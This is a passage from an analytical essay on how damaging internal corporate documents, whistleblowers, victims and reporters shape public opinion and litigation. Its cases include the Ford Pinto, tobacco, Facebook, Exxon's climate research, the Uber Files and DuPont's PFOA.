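Tetlock's group did not study companies, but the result may explain why a careful analysis did so little to help Viscusi's carmaker. A cost-benefit memo is written evidence that someone considered the trade-off, and a more thorough memo suggests that they thought about it for longer. A company might do better by showing that the money it saved had protected other people, which would make its choice more like the one between the two boys. Hospitals and governments can sometimes say this truthfully, but a carmaker would find it difficult because most of the savings go to shareholders and customers.

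Knowledge of a harm also affects whether people call it intentional. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a New York park about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme for the profits. Of those who read this story, 82 percent said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment, and he cared just as little, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. This fits the suggestion that critics can make a harm described as inadvertent look intentional by showing that managers knew about it. But Knobe didn't test a version in which the chairman was unaware of the harm, so his experiment doesn't measure how much that knowledge affected people's answers.

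A damaging document can show that a company knew of a danger, that it put a price on the harm, and that it told the public something else. None of these experiments separates the effects of all three. Viscusi's results fit the Pinto case best, because people mainly remembered the price put on a life. The tobacco documents and Facebook's research contained little such pricing, and critics relied on the contrast between the companies' private and public statements. Lying is probably at least as damaging as pricing a life, since it takes away customers' chance to avoid the danger and the law punishes fraud directly, but this is a guess based on these cases.

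### When the critics come second

Jurors hear both accounts within a few weeks, whereas the public may hear the industry's account for years before a document appears. Experiments on competing frames come closer to the public's situation, though they concern government policies.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested arguments (frames) about limiting a city's growth and about letting a hate group hold a rally. They sorted the frames into strong and weak based on how persuasive a separate group of people found them. Participants then read different combinations before giving an opinion. Strong frames beat weak ones even when participants saw the weak frame more than once, and strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out.

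This is somewhat circular, because a strong frame is by definition one that people in the pretest found persuasive. The experiment therefore suggests that repetition can't make up for a poor argument, but critics can't learn from it what would make a good one. A strong frame doesn't have to be accurate, either. Chong and Druckman have warned against confusing strong frames with sound ones, and the misread Pinto memo was plainly a strong frame.

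In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same two researchers spread the arguments out over time. According to The Journalist's Resource, their experiment on the Patriot Act had 1,302 participants and lasted ten days, and their experiment on urban growth had 749 and lasted 21 days. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, expanded the government's surveillance powers. Some participants read that the law helped to stop terrorists and, ten days later, that it threatened civil liberties. Others read the arguments in the opposite order or both at once.

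Participants who read both arguments at once ended up with roughly the opinions they would have held if they had read neither. When they read the arguments ten days apart, most people favoured the one they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. But people who had evaluated the first argument as they read it tended to keep the opinion they had formed and discount what came later. Chong and Druckman extended this work in *Counterframing Effects* (2013) and concluded that a counterframe's success depends on when it arrives, how often people hear each side, and how firmly they hold their first opinion.

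Framing has modest effects. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes, small effects when participants met competing frames, and negligible effects on behavior. Frames may matter even less in a heated public dispute. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) found that during a Swiss referendum on immigration, voters responded to frames by moving closer to the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favored. Researchers often choose subjects on which people have no settled view, which probably makes framing look more powerful than it is.

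### What this predicts for an old industry account

Participants in the framing experiments did not read about companies or leaked files, so the predictions here are inferences. A long-standing industry account should be most vulnerable among people who absorbed it without much thought. A recent headline may influence them more than years of advertising. But the headline's effect will fade too, so critics would need a supply of new revelations, or something lasting such as a court ruling, to keep their gains.

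People who have thought the matter through should be much harder to persuade. Many smokers had done so, because they had to explain to themselves why they kept smoking. Gallup's polls on smoking weakly support both predictions, since blame on the companies rose only briefly around major legal news and most Americans kept blaming smokers.

Timing should also matter for the company's reply. If opposing arguments cancel out when people read them together, the company does best to get its answer into the first article. Ford's supporters had no detailed answer to the memo for fourteen years. Facebook answered within days, but press coverage still went against it, which suggests that a fast reply helps little when it is weak or when the company has withheld the records that would support it.

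Speaking first or last should be less of an advantage in court than in public debate, since jurors hear both sides at length and have to reach a decision. If so, the strength of the evidence should matter more in court. That may partly explain why plaintiffs began to win tobacco cases in the 1990s while the polls hardly moved.

### A reason not to look

If juries punish a company for having studied a danger, its lawyers have a reason to discourage the study. Viscusi argued that the courts' hostility to carmakers' risk analyses had led GM not to think about safety systematically, and he blamed this incentive for the weak safety culture behind the company's 2014 ignition-switch recall. The switch, fitted in about 2.6 million cars, could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

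Some of what investigators found at GM supports him. A 2008 training presentation told staff to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who led the company's internal inquiry, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. But fear of juries can't explain everything. In 2005 GM managers considered changes to the switch but rejected them because none offered "an acceptable business case". They had classed the stalling as an inconvenience, and the staff involved had not understood that it disabled the airbags, so they considered the cost of a repair but not the deaths.

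In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi proposed a safe harbor that would give companies some legal protection for their safety analyses if they used the government's value of a life. This would remove one reason for companies to remain wilfully ignorant. But the value of a life is only one input, and the company supplies the others. Ford's memo used the regulator's figure for a death and still reached a doubtful result because of its count of injuries. A court would have to examine the whole analysis before deciding whether to protect it, and courts already do much of this at trial.

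The incentive to avoid research is also limited. Viscusi's mock jurors punished companies that had studied a risk and then did not fix it. A company that finds a danger and fixes it has far less to fear from its records, and one that never tests its products may be negligent for that reason alone. The incentive is strongest for a company that suspects the answer will be bad and doesn't want to pay for the remedy, which unfortunately discourages the studies that outsiders most need.

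Meta may have responded to the Facebook Files by restricting its own safety research. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had told Congress that, after Frances Haugen's leak, company lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

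## What do victims, whistleblowers and reporters add?

Documents seldom damage a company much until someone finds them, explains them and shows who got hurt. Researchers have mostly studied these jobs separately, with uneven results. Employees expose more corporate frauds than auditors or the main financial regulator do. Investigative reporters sometimes change policy, though often by working with officials rather than by arousing the public. The evidence that one appealing victim moves people more than a statistic now looks weak, though it looked strong twenty years ago.

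### One girl or three million children

Psychologists call people's greater willingness to help a specific person than anonymous or statistical victims the identifiable-victim effect. In 1987, for example, strangers sent more than $700,000 to help Jessica McClure, a toddler who had fallen down a well in Texas. The economist Thomas Schelling had written in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe that mostly vanish when the death is a statistic.

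The toddler's case is poor evidence that identifying a victim is enough to make people more generous, because the public knew so much about her. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) removed nearly all such information. In a laboratory game, some participants lost their money, and others could give them some of their own. The givers knew the loser only as a number, yet they gave more when the number had already been drawn than when it was about to be drawn. Donors to a housing charity also gave more when they read that a family "has been selected" for a house than when they read that one "will be selected".

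In a better-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Those who saw a photograph and short description of one African girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.17. Other participants first read a short lesson about this effect. The lesson reduced the average gift to $1.36 among those shown the girl and did not increase gifts among those shown the statistics.

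Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, compared one victim with a group of eight and found that identifying victims increased help mainly when there was only one. *Helping one or helping many?*, a review covering 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows.

But the average effect of identifying a victim is small. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even with a single identified victim, the correlation was only 0.10. The effect was reliable mainly when researchers asked for money and showed a photograph of a child living in poverty who bore little responsibility for that poverty.

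Then Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment with the girl's photograph and estimated the photograph's effect at zero. At the top of the margin of error, it would explain 0.3 percent of the variation in donations. The donations were hypothetical, which may have weakened the effect, since people find it easy to be generous to everyone when they don't have to give real money. But another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with about 2,000 Americans and also found no difference between an identified and an unidentified victim.

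These findings are about charity, but a dispute over a product also has a culprit to identify. In a later experiment, Small and Loewenstein found that people were angrier at a wrongdoer, and punished him more, when he was identified rather than anonymous. If that holds up, critics may gain as much by naming the executive who refused a repair as by showing the person who got burned. It would be unwise to rely on this result, though, because it is closely related to the finding about the photograph.

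Victims also matter, apart from any sympathy they draw, because a private plaintiff generally has to show that the product injured someone. Without victims, most of the lawsuits that uncover documents would never start.

### When the victim chose the product

Identifying a victim can also backfire. In 2011 the psychologist Tehila Kogut found that identifying someone could make people less willing to help him if he seemed responsible for his own trouble. In a related 1988 study, Bernard Weiner and colleagues found that students pitied people with conditions such as blindness, which they thought nobody could have prevented. The students felt more anger and less pity toward people with drug addictions, who they thought had brought the problem on themselves.

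This tendency helped the cigarette companies' lawyers in the Cipollone trial because they could blame a particular smoker who had ignored her husband's pleas to stop, which they couldn't have done with a statistic about lung cancer.

Children largely escape this charge because few people think they can weigh a distant risk. American courts similarly tend to judge a child's carelessness by what is reasonable at that age, and many won't find a very young child careless at all. Richard Grimshaw was even harder to blame because he was a passenger and hadn't chosen the Pinto or the road.

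Even when the victim is a child, a company can blame the parents, who bought the phone and could have taken it away. A jury may also blame someone who started as a child for continuing as an adult, as it did with Cipollone. Critics therefore have a stronger case when the harm comes soon after a child starts using the product, as with a burn or an eating disorder, than when it takes forty years.

### Who exposes a fraud?

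The best data on insiders come from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets of at least $750 million between 1996 and 2004. They took the cases from shareholders' lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's management or board.

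| Who exposed it | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |

No group dominates in exposing fraud. But when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to the frauds that led to the largest settlements and fines, the media's share rose to 24 percent, probably because a reporter gains more from exposing a famous company than an obscure one.

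Employees come across evidence through their work, and they seem more likely to report it when they can be paid for it. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in the sample, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The sample's successful claimants received $46.7 million on average. Employees usually can't make such a claim about a dangerous product that the government didn't pay for.

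Employees who blow the whistle often face serious consequences. Of those whose names became public, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. In 45 percent of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Several whistleblowers told reporters that they wouldn't do it again.

These figures cover frauds on investors, so they may not apply to cars or cigarettes. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, and frauds that stayed hidden can't be counted. The employees' share may also be too low, since a reporter who seemed to find a story unaided may have had a secret tip.

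The researchers also looked only for whoever started a scandal. They credited the exposure of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an insider who comes forward later can still supply proof that executives knew about the problem. Watkins had warned Enron's chairman in writing, which made it much harder for him to say that nobody had told him.

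### What an insider can do with a file

A company can respond to a leaked document by questioning whether it is genuine or complete, saying that outsiders have misunderstood it, or saying that no one important read it. Someone who worked at the company can answer each of these objections.

A party that wants to use a document in court normally has to offer some evidence that it is genuine, and a witness who wrote, received or handled it can provide that evidence. This testimony matters most for leaked documents, because a company can seldom deny that papers it produced in discovery are its own.

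Interpreting leaked documents takes longer than handing them over. Frances Haugen gave legislators a copy of Facebook's research and then spent months explaining it. According to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, she appeared before the American, British, European and French legislatures and proposed remedies such as independent audits of the company's data. The files contained no recommendation on whether to break Facebook up, but she argued against it because smaller companies would have the same reason to promote whatever held people's attention.

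Insiders are perhaps most useful for showing intent. Memos rarely record what managers said to one another, or whether they had read the report attached to an email. Harley Copp could testify about what managers at Ford had known, and Jeffrey Wigand about what managers at Brown & Williamson had known. A company's lawyers can cross-examine a witness but not a memo. This is a risk for the critics, but testimony that survives cross-examination is more persuasive.

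A whistleblower's knowledge also has limits. Facebook's spokespeople said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had not attended decision-making meetings with top executives, and was testifying about matters outside her job. They had a point about the research on teenagers, but it damaged her less because she was giving people the company's own slides instead of asking them to take her word for it.

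### Do investigations work by making people angry?

Journalists and campaigners often assume that when a reporter reveals a wrong, the public becomes angry and politicians then respond. A group of researchers based mainly at Northwestern University tested this idea, which they called the mobilization model. They learned about investigations in advance, so they could survey people before and after publication.

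Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) found in *Media and agenda setting* that the public and government policymakers both considered fraud in home health care more important after a television report on it. Policy changed too, but the researchers attributed this to journalists and government staff working together rather than to the shift in opinion. Protess, Leff and colleagues (1985) found in *Uncovering rape* that a newspaper series on rape had less influence on opinion than the television report had. In *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking*, Protess, Cook and colleagues (1987) found that an investigation of toxic waste hardly affected the public but did change policymakers' attitudes. New policy again came from collaboration between reporters and officials.

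The group collected six such cases in a book, *The Journalism of Outrage*. Kramer's review of the book, *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, summarises the main result as an inconsistent relationship between public opinion and policy. Some investigations led to reform without public outcry, and others caused an outcry but no reform.

Six investigations from the 1980s can't show how often each outcome occurs, and they don't show that the journalism caused the reforms. Officials who already wanted a new rule may have welcomed the reporting as an occasion to act, in which case they deserve some of the credit. But the studies make it doubtful that reform requires public anger. The Pinto recall also suggests that it doesn't, since the regulator opened its investigation within a week of Mother Jones's news conference, which left little time for public opinion to change.

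In *Issues Around Impact*, Tofel gives more recent examples from ProPublica, the non-profit news organisation where he was then president. In 2010 ProPublica and National Public Radio reported that the Pentagon was failing to recognise brain injuries among American troops. Millions of people heard the radio programmes, but by Tofel's account the Pentagon changed its policies only after the stories also ran in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper with about 300,000 daily readers, many of them in the armed forces. Similarly, the Department of Education dropped a wasteful system for disabled student borrowers only after ProPublica published in the Chronicle of Higher Education, which had a print circulation below 65,000.

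Tofel concluded that in most cases a few decision-makers determine whether an investigation has any effect. He was well placed to know, but he was also writing about his own organisation's successes. The smaller newspaper was the last to cover both stories, so it may only have added to pressure from earlier coverage. A later dissertation found that investigative journalists contacted policymakers about their stories more often than reporters had two decades earlier, though most still believed that the public played a crucial part.

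### Reporters live off lawsuits

Reporters depend heavily on material that courts and regulators have forced into the open. *Law as Source* (2020), by the law professor Roy Shapira, describes how the Boston Globe investigated sexual abuse by Catholic priests. The reporters noticed the pattern by counting lawsuits against individual priests, then found internal Church documents attached to motions in the court files. Shapira wrote for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that legal documents had played a crucial role in more than half of the Pulitzer-winning investigations he examined from the previous 20 years.

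Prizes go to investigations that worked, so this figure doesn't show how often reporters searched court files and found nothing. Still, a judge's opinion or a regulator's report organizes a mass of facts, which saves a reporter months. In ProMarket, Shapira added that a reporter who accurately reports court documents is practically safe from a libel suit. That protection would have helped ABC and CBS in their dealings with cigarette companies in 1995.

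Reporters help regulators and lawyers as well as getting help from them. An article can put pressure on a regulator or show lawyers which records to demand, as happened with the Pinto and Facebook. A protective order or a confidential settlement interrupts this exchange, which gives a company a reason to pay well for such a settlement even when it expects to win.

### Attacking the scientist

A company that can't easily rebut the evidence may attack the person who presents it. The campaign against Stanton Glantz, the researcher who later received the Brown & Williamson papers, is unusually well documented because the tobacco companies' files became public. Landman and Glantz (2009) drew on about 500 of these files in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*. They acknowledge that the article is open to charges of bias because Glantz was writing about his own treatment,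 but the invoices and memos they cite came from the companies themselves.

In 1990, Glantz and a colleague estimated that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 American non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them through heart disease. Thomas Bliley, the congressman who would release 39,000 secret tobacco documents eight years later, called the claim about heart deaths "outlandish". After the journal Circulation published the estimate, it printed three critical letters. The industry had generated all three, but only one disclosed the connection. The Tobacco Institute paid another consultant $3,867 for a letter that Circulation rejected.

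In 1994 Glantz won a three-year grant of nearly $600,000 from the National Cancer Institute. Part of the project compared tobacco companies' donations to state legislators with how those legislators voted. Philip Morris then drafted "Action Plan: Scientists", which proposed using "credible third parties" to raise doubts about researchers' integrity. Glantz was the only scientist it named.

Much of what the plan described soon happened. In March 1995 a group calling itself the 130/10 Club ran an advertisement against the grant in the Washington Times. Its organiser also ran a smokers' group that Philip Morris supported, though a company representative denied any part in the effort. That summer, a House committee inserted language to stop the grant. Glantz heard about it because the sister of one of his researchers interned for a member of the subcommittee.

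Glantz had strong defenders. The American Cancer Society lobbied the subcommittee's chairman in his home district, and 29 prominent physicians and academics signed an advertisement in the New York Times. In 1996 the Cancer Institute stopped funding the work on campaign donations but let him spend the money on the rest of the project. The American Cancer Society then paid $74,000 for the dropped part.

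The industry's allies tried again in 1997, when a new group, Californians for Scientific Integrity, sued the University of California over a study in which Glantz had found that smoking bans did not hurt restaurants' sales. The president of the National Smokers Alliance, which a public relations firm had set up for Philip Morris, organised the suit and told recruits they would pay nothing. A court dismissed the suit that November, and appeals failed.

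The campaign did not silence Glantz, who published the Brown & Williamson papers during it. But he had the support of tenure-track colleagues, university lawyers and a national charity, and the university's staff still spent a great deal of time on the lawsuit. A researcher at a small college might have dropped the subject. Landman and Glantz thought such attacks could discourage others from entering the field, which is plausible, but nobody has counted the studies that scientists decided not to do.

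### Painting Haugen as a partisan

Facebook called the documents that Haugen copied "stolen", though it never sued her. Some conservative commentators presented her as a Democratic operative. Grow Progress, a campaign-research firm, and Strategic Victory Fund, a progressive funding group, tested that attack in November 2021. Berezin reported the results for Grow Progress in *Regulating Facebook*.

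An initial survey of 782 people found that 44 percent wanted more regulation of Facebook and 41 percent did not, with almost no difference between the parties. The firm then divided 1,199 other adults into six groups. One read only an unrelated message. The other five read a statement from commentator Ben Shapiro's attack on Haugen, which called her "a partisan activist" and mentioned her donations to Democrats. Four of those five groups then read an argument for regulation.

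The attack alone lowered support for regulation by 10 points overall and by 20 points among Donald Trump's voters. It had no real effect on Joe Biden's voters. Two of the replies eliminated the drop among Trump voters. One quoted Roger Wicker, a Republican senator, on Facebook's research about teenage girls. The other appealed to law and order and accused Facebook of breaking the law.

The test was small for the conclusions the firm drew. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be about 10 points. The figures for Trump voters are even less reliable. Berezin also wrote that the effect of the attack "wasn't durable", but everyone answered straight after reading, so the test couldn't measure how long any effect lasted. The replies also came last, an advantage that Chong and Druckman had found to matter a good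 deal.

The four replies described what Facebook had done or quoted politicians whom conservatives might trust. None defended Haugen or mentioned her donations. Critics may therefore be able to answer an attack on a whistleblower without vouching for her, if other people can check what she disclosed.

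## When have damaging documents failed?

Damaging documents have achieved the least when critics could not link them to both an injured person and a product decision that the company could be ordered to reverse. Exxon's climate research and the Uber Files both drew heavy coverage, but critics have won little in court with either. By contrast, the makers of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, eventually paid billions of dollars after a farmer's lawyer obtained their records.

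### What the wins leave out

Critics had damaging documents about the Pinto, cigarettes and Facebook, but this alone can't show that the documents helped. Suppose critics take on 100 companies, win ten times, and have damaging documents in eight of those wins. If they have documents in 80 of the 100 disputes, they win 8 of 80 with documents and 2 of 20 without, which is 10 percent either way, so the documents make no difference. If they have documents in only 16 disputes, they win half the time with them and about 2 percent of the time without. Someone who studies only the ten wins can't tell which of these is true.

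Cases where damaging documents failed are hard to find, partly because companies settle weak and strong cases alike under confidentiality agreements. Documents may also surface because a case is already strong, since lawyers spend money on discovery when they expect to win. A win then makes the documents famous, so they look more decisive than they were.

Even the three winning cases include defeats, such as Ford's acquittal in Indiana and Congress's failure to pass a child-safety law after the Facebook Files. Exxon and Uber are a better test because critics had strong documents from the start and gained less overall. But almost everyone who follows the subject has heard of both cases, so they aren't typical failures.

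### What Exxon's scientists forecast

In 2015 journalists found records in which Exxon's scientists had warned executives since 1977 that burning fossil fuels could heat the planet dangerously. Campaigners summed up the charge as "Exxon knew". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how good that knowledge was by comparing 16 temperature forecasts with the warming that followed. They found the forecasts, which dated from 1977 to 2003, by searching 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications.

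The researchers counted a forecast as accurate if the difference between the predicted and observed warming was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 forecasts were accurate, two predicted too much warming, and four predicted too little. Some documents contained several versions of one forecast, and when the researchers counted each set once, 10 of 12 were accurate, so they reported the share of accurate forecasts as 63 to 83 percent. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in academic and government forecasts of the period.

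This test is easier for vague forecasts to pass, because wide error bars leave more room to be right. But the forecasts also did well, averaging 67 percent, on a measure where a perfect match scores 100 percent and a forecast no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

The forecasts' impressive accuracy is weaker proof of knowledge than it seems, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could know they would come true. Managers did know, or could easily have known, that their own scientists broadly agreed with those outside the company, which makes Exxon's later public statements hard to defend. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". By then, the company's own scientists had been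 reporting such predictions for more than twenty years.

Exxon can reply that it hid very little. Five of the 12 documents containing forecasts were peer-reviewed publications, and government scientists knew as much as Exxon's did. Ford's crash tests, by contrast, contained facts about the Pinto that outsiders did not have. Exxon could still have deceived motorists, since few of them read climate journals. But its reply makes it harder to argue that regulators would have acted sooner if they had seen the files.

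Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. Others can check their work because the forecasts come from Exxon's own records.

### A securities case without a misled investor

New York's attorney general began investigating Exxon in 2015 and sued in 2018. The suit concerned what Exxon had told investors between 2013 and 2016 about how it prepared for future climate rules, and had little to do with the old research. Those statements were mainly in two reports that Exxon published in exchange for shareholders withdrawing two proposals. The state alleged that Exxon told investors it assumed one future cost for carbon emissions but used lower figures in its own planning. Exxon said the two sets of figures served different purposes.

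Over three and a half years, Exxon gave New York State millions of pages of documents and produced dozens of witnesses. But the state called no investor who claimed that Exxon had misled them, as Anderson (2020), one of the company's lawyers, pointed out in a letter to a federal appeals court. On the last day of the trial, the state dropped two of its four claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case*. The dropped claims alleged that Exxon had schemed to mislead investors and that investors had relied on its figures.

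The state did not have to prove intent or reliance for its remaining claims, but it had to show that Exxon had made false statements that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not shown this. He added that nothing in his opinion excused Exxon for contributing to climate change, but that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case" (MPR News, *Exxon wins New York climate change case*, 2019). The state did not appeal.

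A judge decided the case without a jury and didn't have to consider whether Exxon had lied to the public about climate science, so the result is poor evidence of how jurors would react to the old research. The result does suggest that the power to compel documents isn't enough to win, because the state used that power for years and still couldn't prove its particular claim.

### Emissions or deception?

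Many states, cities and counties have sued oil companies for misleading the public and for the costs of climate change. The oil companies Exxon and Suncor told the US Supreme Court that nearly 60 governments had brought such suits, according to Claims Journal's *Facing Climate Lawsuits, Big Oil Again Turns to Supreme Court* (2026). Kusnetz (2026) wrote in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that more than two dozen similar claims were at stake there.

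The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and Suncor in 2018 and have still not had a trial. For much of that time, the two sides fought over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. Colorado's highest court let it proceed in 2025, and the companies took it to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on October 5, 2026. The companies argue, with the Trump administration's support, that federal law prevents states from penalising anyone for emissions that cross state borders.

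Each side offered the justices a different frame. Boulder's lawyer told them, "This case is not about emissions," and said it was about deception. That would make it resemble the tobacco cases, and states have long allowed people to sue over lies. But if the case is about emissions, it faces what Justice Brett Kavanaugh called a "wall of precedents" limiting states' power over pollution from elsewhere. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reported that several justices doubted the companies' broadest constitutional argument, but that much of the questioning treated the case as a dispute about pollution.

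The court may also decide that it is too early to rule, because no Colorado court has reached a final judgment. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns shares in oil companies, is not taking part, so the remaining eight justices could split evenly. A broad ruling for the companies could end many of the suits, even if the documents are damaging.

Lower courts have been more receptive. In November 2026 an Oregon judge denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss a suit by Multnomah County (2026) for more than $51 billion. The judge accepted that emissions help explain how the county was harmed, but held that its claims were about misrepresentation and failure to warn. Two Native American tribes in Washington state have a trial date in February 2028, although the companies had asked for October 2029, according to Law360's *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*.

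A newer suit, unlike the others, concerns one person's death in a heatwave that scientists have said would have been virtually impossible without climate change. Misti Leon's mother died from overheating in Washington state in June 2021, on a day when the temperature reached 108 degrees Fahrenheit. Leon sued several oil companies for wrongful death, and in July 2026 a judge let the case proceed, as Yoder (2026) reported in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*. Leon will still have to link the death to what particular companies said, through decades of emissions from billions of people who burned fuel from those companies and others.

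*New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that Massachusetts has filed previously undisclosed documents in its own suit against Exxon. *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence* (Regunberg, 2026) describes a 1992 paper in which the company considered how melting Arctic ice might affect its profits. These documents may help the state at trial, but critics' main difficulty for ten years has been getting to trial.

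Critics of the fossil fuel industry have done better with the press than with lawmakers. "Exxon knew" became a familiar charge, and in a 2019 Yale survey a majority of Americans said that fossil fuel companies should pay for some of the damage from global warming. New York passed the Climate Change Superfund Act to collect such payments, but in September 2026 a second federal judge ruled that the state had overstepped its authority, according to Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*.

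### Uber agrees that it behaved badly

In July 2022 the Guardian and other news organisations began publishing articles based on more than 124,000 records from the ride-hailing company Uber, dating from 2013 to 2017. More than 180 reporters had searched the files, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinated the work. Mark MacGann, who had led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, soon identified himself as the source.

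The Uber files described a company that knowingly broke taxi laws, cut off its computers during police raids and secretly courted politicians, including Emmanuel Macron, then France's economy minister. When colleagues warned that taxi drivers might attack Uber's drivers at a protest in Paris, the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wrote that violence would guarantee success. His spokeswoman denied that he had ever wanted to endanger drivers.

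France held the most thorough inquiry. A parliamentary committee met 31 times and heard more than 85 hours of testimony, according to the records of the Assemblée nationale. Its July 2023 report, *Révélations des Uber files* (Simonnet, 2023), criticised Macron's "privileged" and "opaque" relationship with Uber. Simonnet, the committee's rapporteur, belonged to a left-wing party that opposed Macron, while its chairman belonged to Macron's own party. The committee could question witnesses but could not fine Uber or compensate anyone. Macron, by then president, had already said he would do the same again.

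The European Union passed a law on the rights of people who work through apps, but it was proposed before the leak. In December 2021, seven months before the first article, the European Commission proposed treating many of these workers as employees, as La France insoumise's *Emmanuel Macron, VRP d'Uber devenu président de la République* (2022) mentions. Competition Policy International thought the leak might help the proposal. The version the EU adopted in 2024 was weaker and left each country to write its own test for who counts as an employee. Uber also agreed that year to pay about A$272 million to Australian taxi and hire-car drivers and owners, but their lawyers had sued in 2019, before the leak.

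Uber's defence was unusual and probably effective. The company said that it had changed in 2017, when lawsuits and investigations forced out Kalanick and other executives, and it asked the public "to judge us by what we've done over the last five years" (Taylor, 2022). It didn't dispute the documents or say that reporters had taken them out of context. This left critics with little to expose, because most people who followed the news already thought of the early Uber as a company that broke rules, and its current managers agreed.

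MacGann's own past may have weakened the effect as well. Botros (2022) noted that the files rarely showed him objecting to the company's methods and often showed him taking part. He knew a great deal because he had been involved, but he could hardly present himself as an employee who had tried to stop the misconduct. In 2022 MacGann also criticised Uber's treatment of drivers, but the old files contained no proof of what the company was doing then.

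### A farmer's cattle and 69,000 blood samples

PFAS resist water, grease and heat, and they hardly break down. The chemical company DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1999 a farmer named Wilbur Tennant sued DuPont because more than 150 of his cattle had died beside its landfill. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 110,000 pages of documents through discovery, as the journalist Nathaniel Rich recounted in the New York Times Magazine in 2016.

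DuPont's documents contained the kind of evidence that had hurt Ford. In 1981, after a study in rats suggested that PFOA damaged the eyes of the unborn, DuPont tested the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical and found eye defects in two. In 1984 it found PFOA in local tap water. In 1991 it set its own safety limit for drinking water, and one district's water contained three times as much. In 1993 it had a possible substitute that seemed less toxic, but it decided to keep PFOA, which went into products earning about $1 billion a year. Yet when a local utility told customers about the chemical in 2000, it passed on DuPont's assurance that the levels were safe.

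In March 2001 Bilott sent regulators a 972-page letter with the most important records. DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from sharing them, and the court refused. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then pursued DuPont for failing to report what it knew about the risks, and the company agreed in 2005 to pay $16.5 million.

The documents showed what DuPont knew but couldn't establish that the water had made anyone ill. As part of its 2004 settlement with local residents, DuPont paid for a panel of three epidemiologists to investigate. About 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute in the residents' later lawsuits that PFOA could cause those conditions, so jurors only had to decide whether it had caused the plaintiff's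 illness.

DuPont lost the first three trials that reached a verdict, and two of the juries added punitive damages. In 2017 it and its successor Chemours settled about 3,550 claims for $671 million. In 2020 a fourth jury awarded about $50 million in a later case, and an appeals court upheld that verdict in 2022. In 2023, 3M, which had made PFOA and sold it to DuPont, agreed to pay public water systems at least $10.3 billion over its PFAS, and DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay nearly $1.2 billion. The EPA set the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024, but said in 2025 that it would drop some of them and give utilities more time to meet the rest. Polls offer little evidence of whom the public blames, but the press largely adopted the critics' account, and Hollywood made a film about Bilott.

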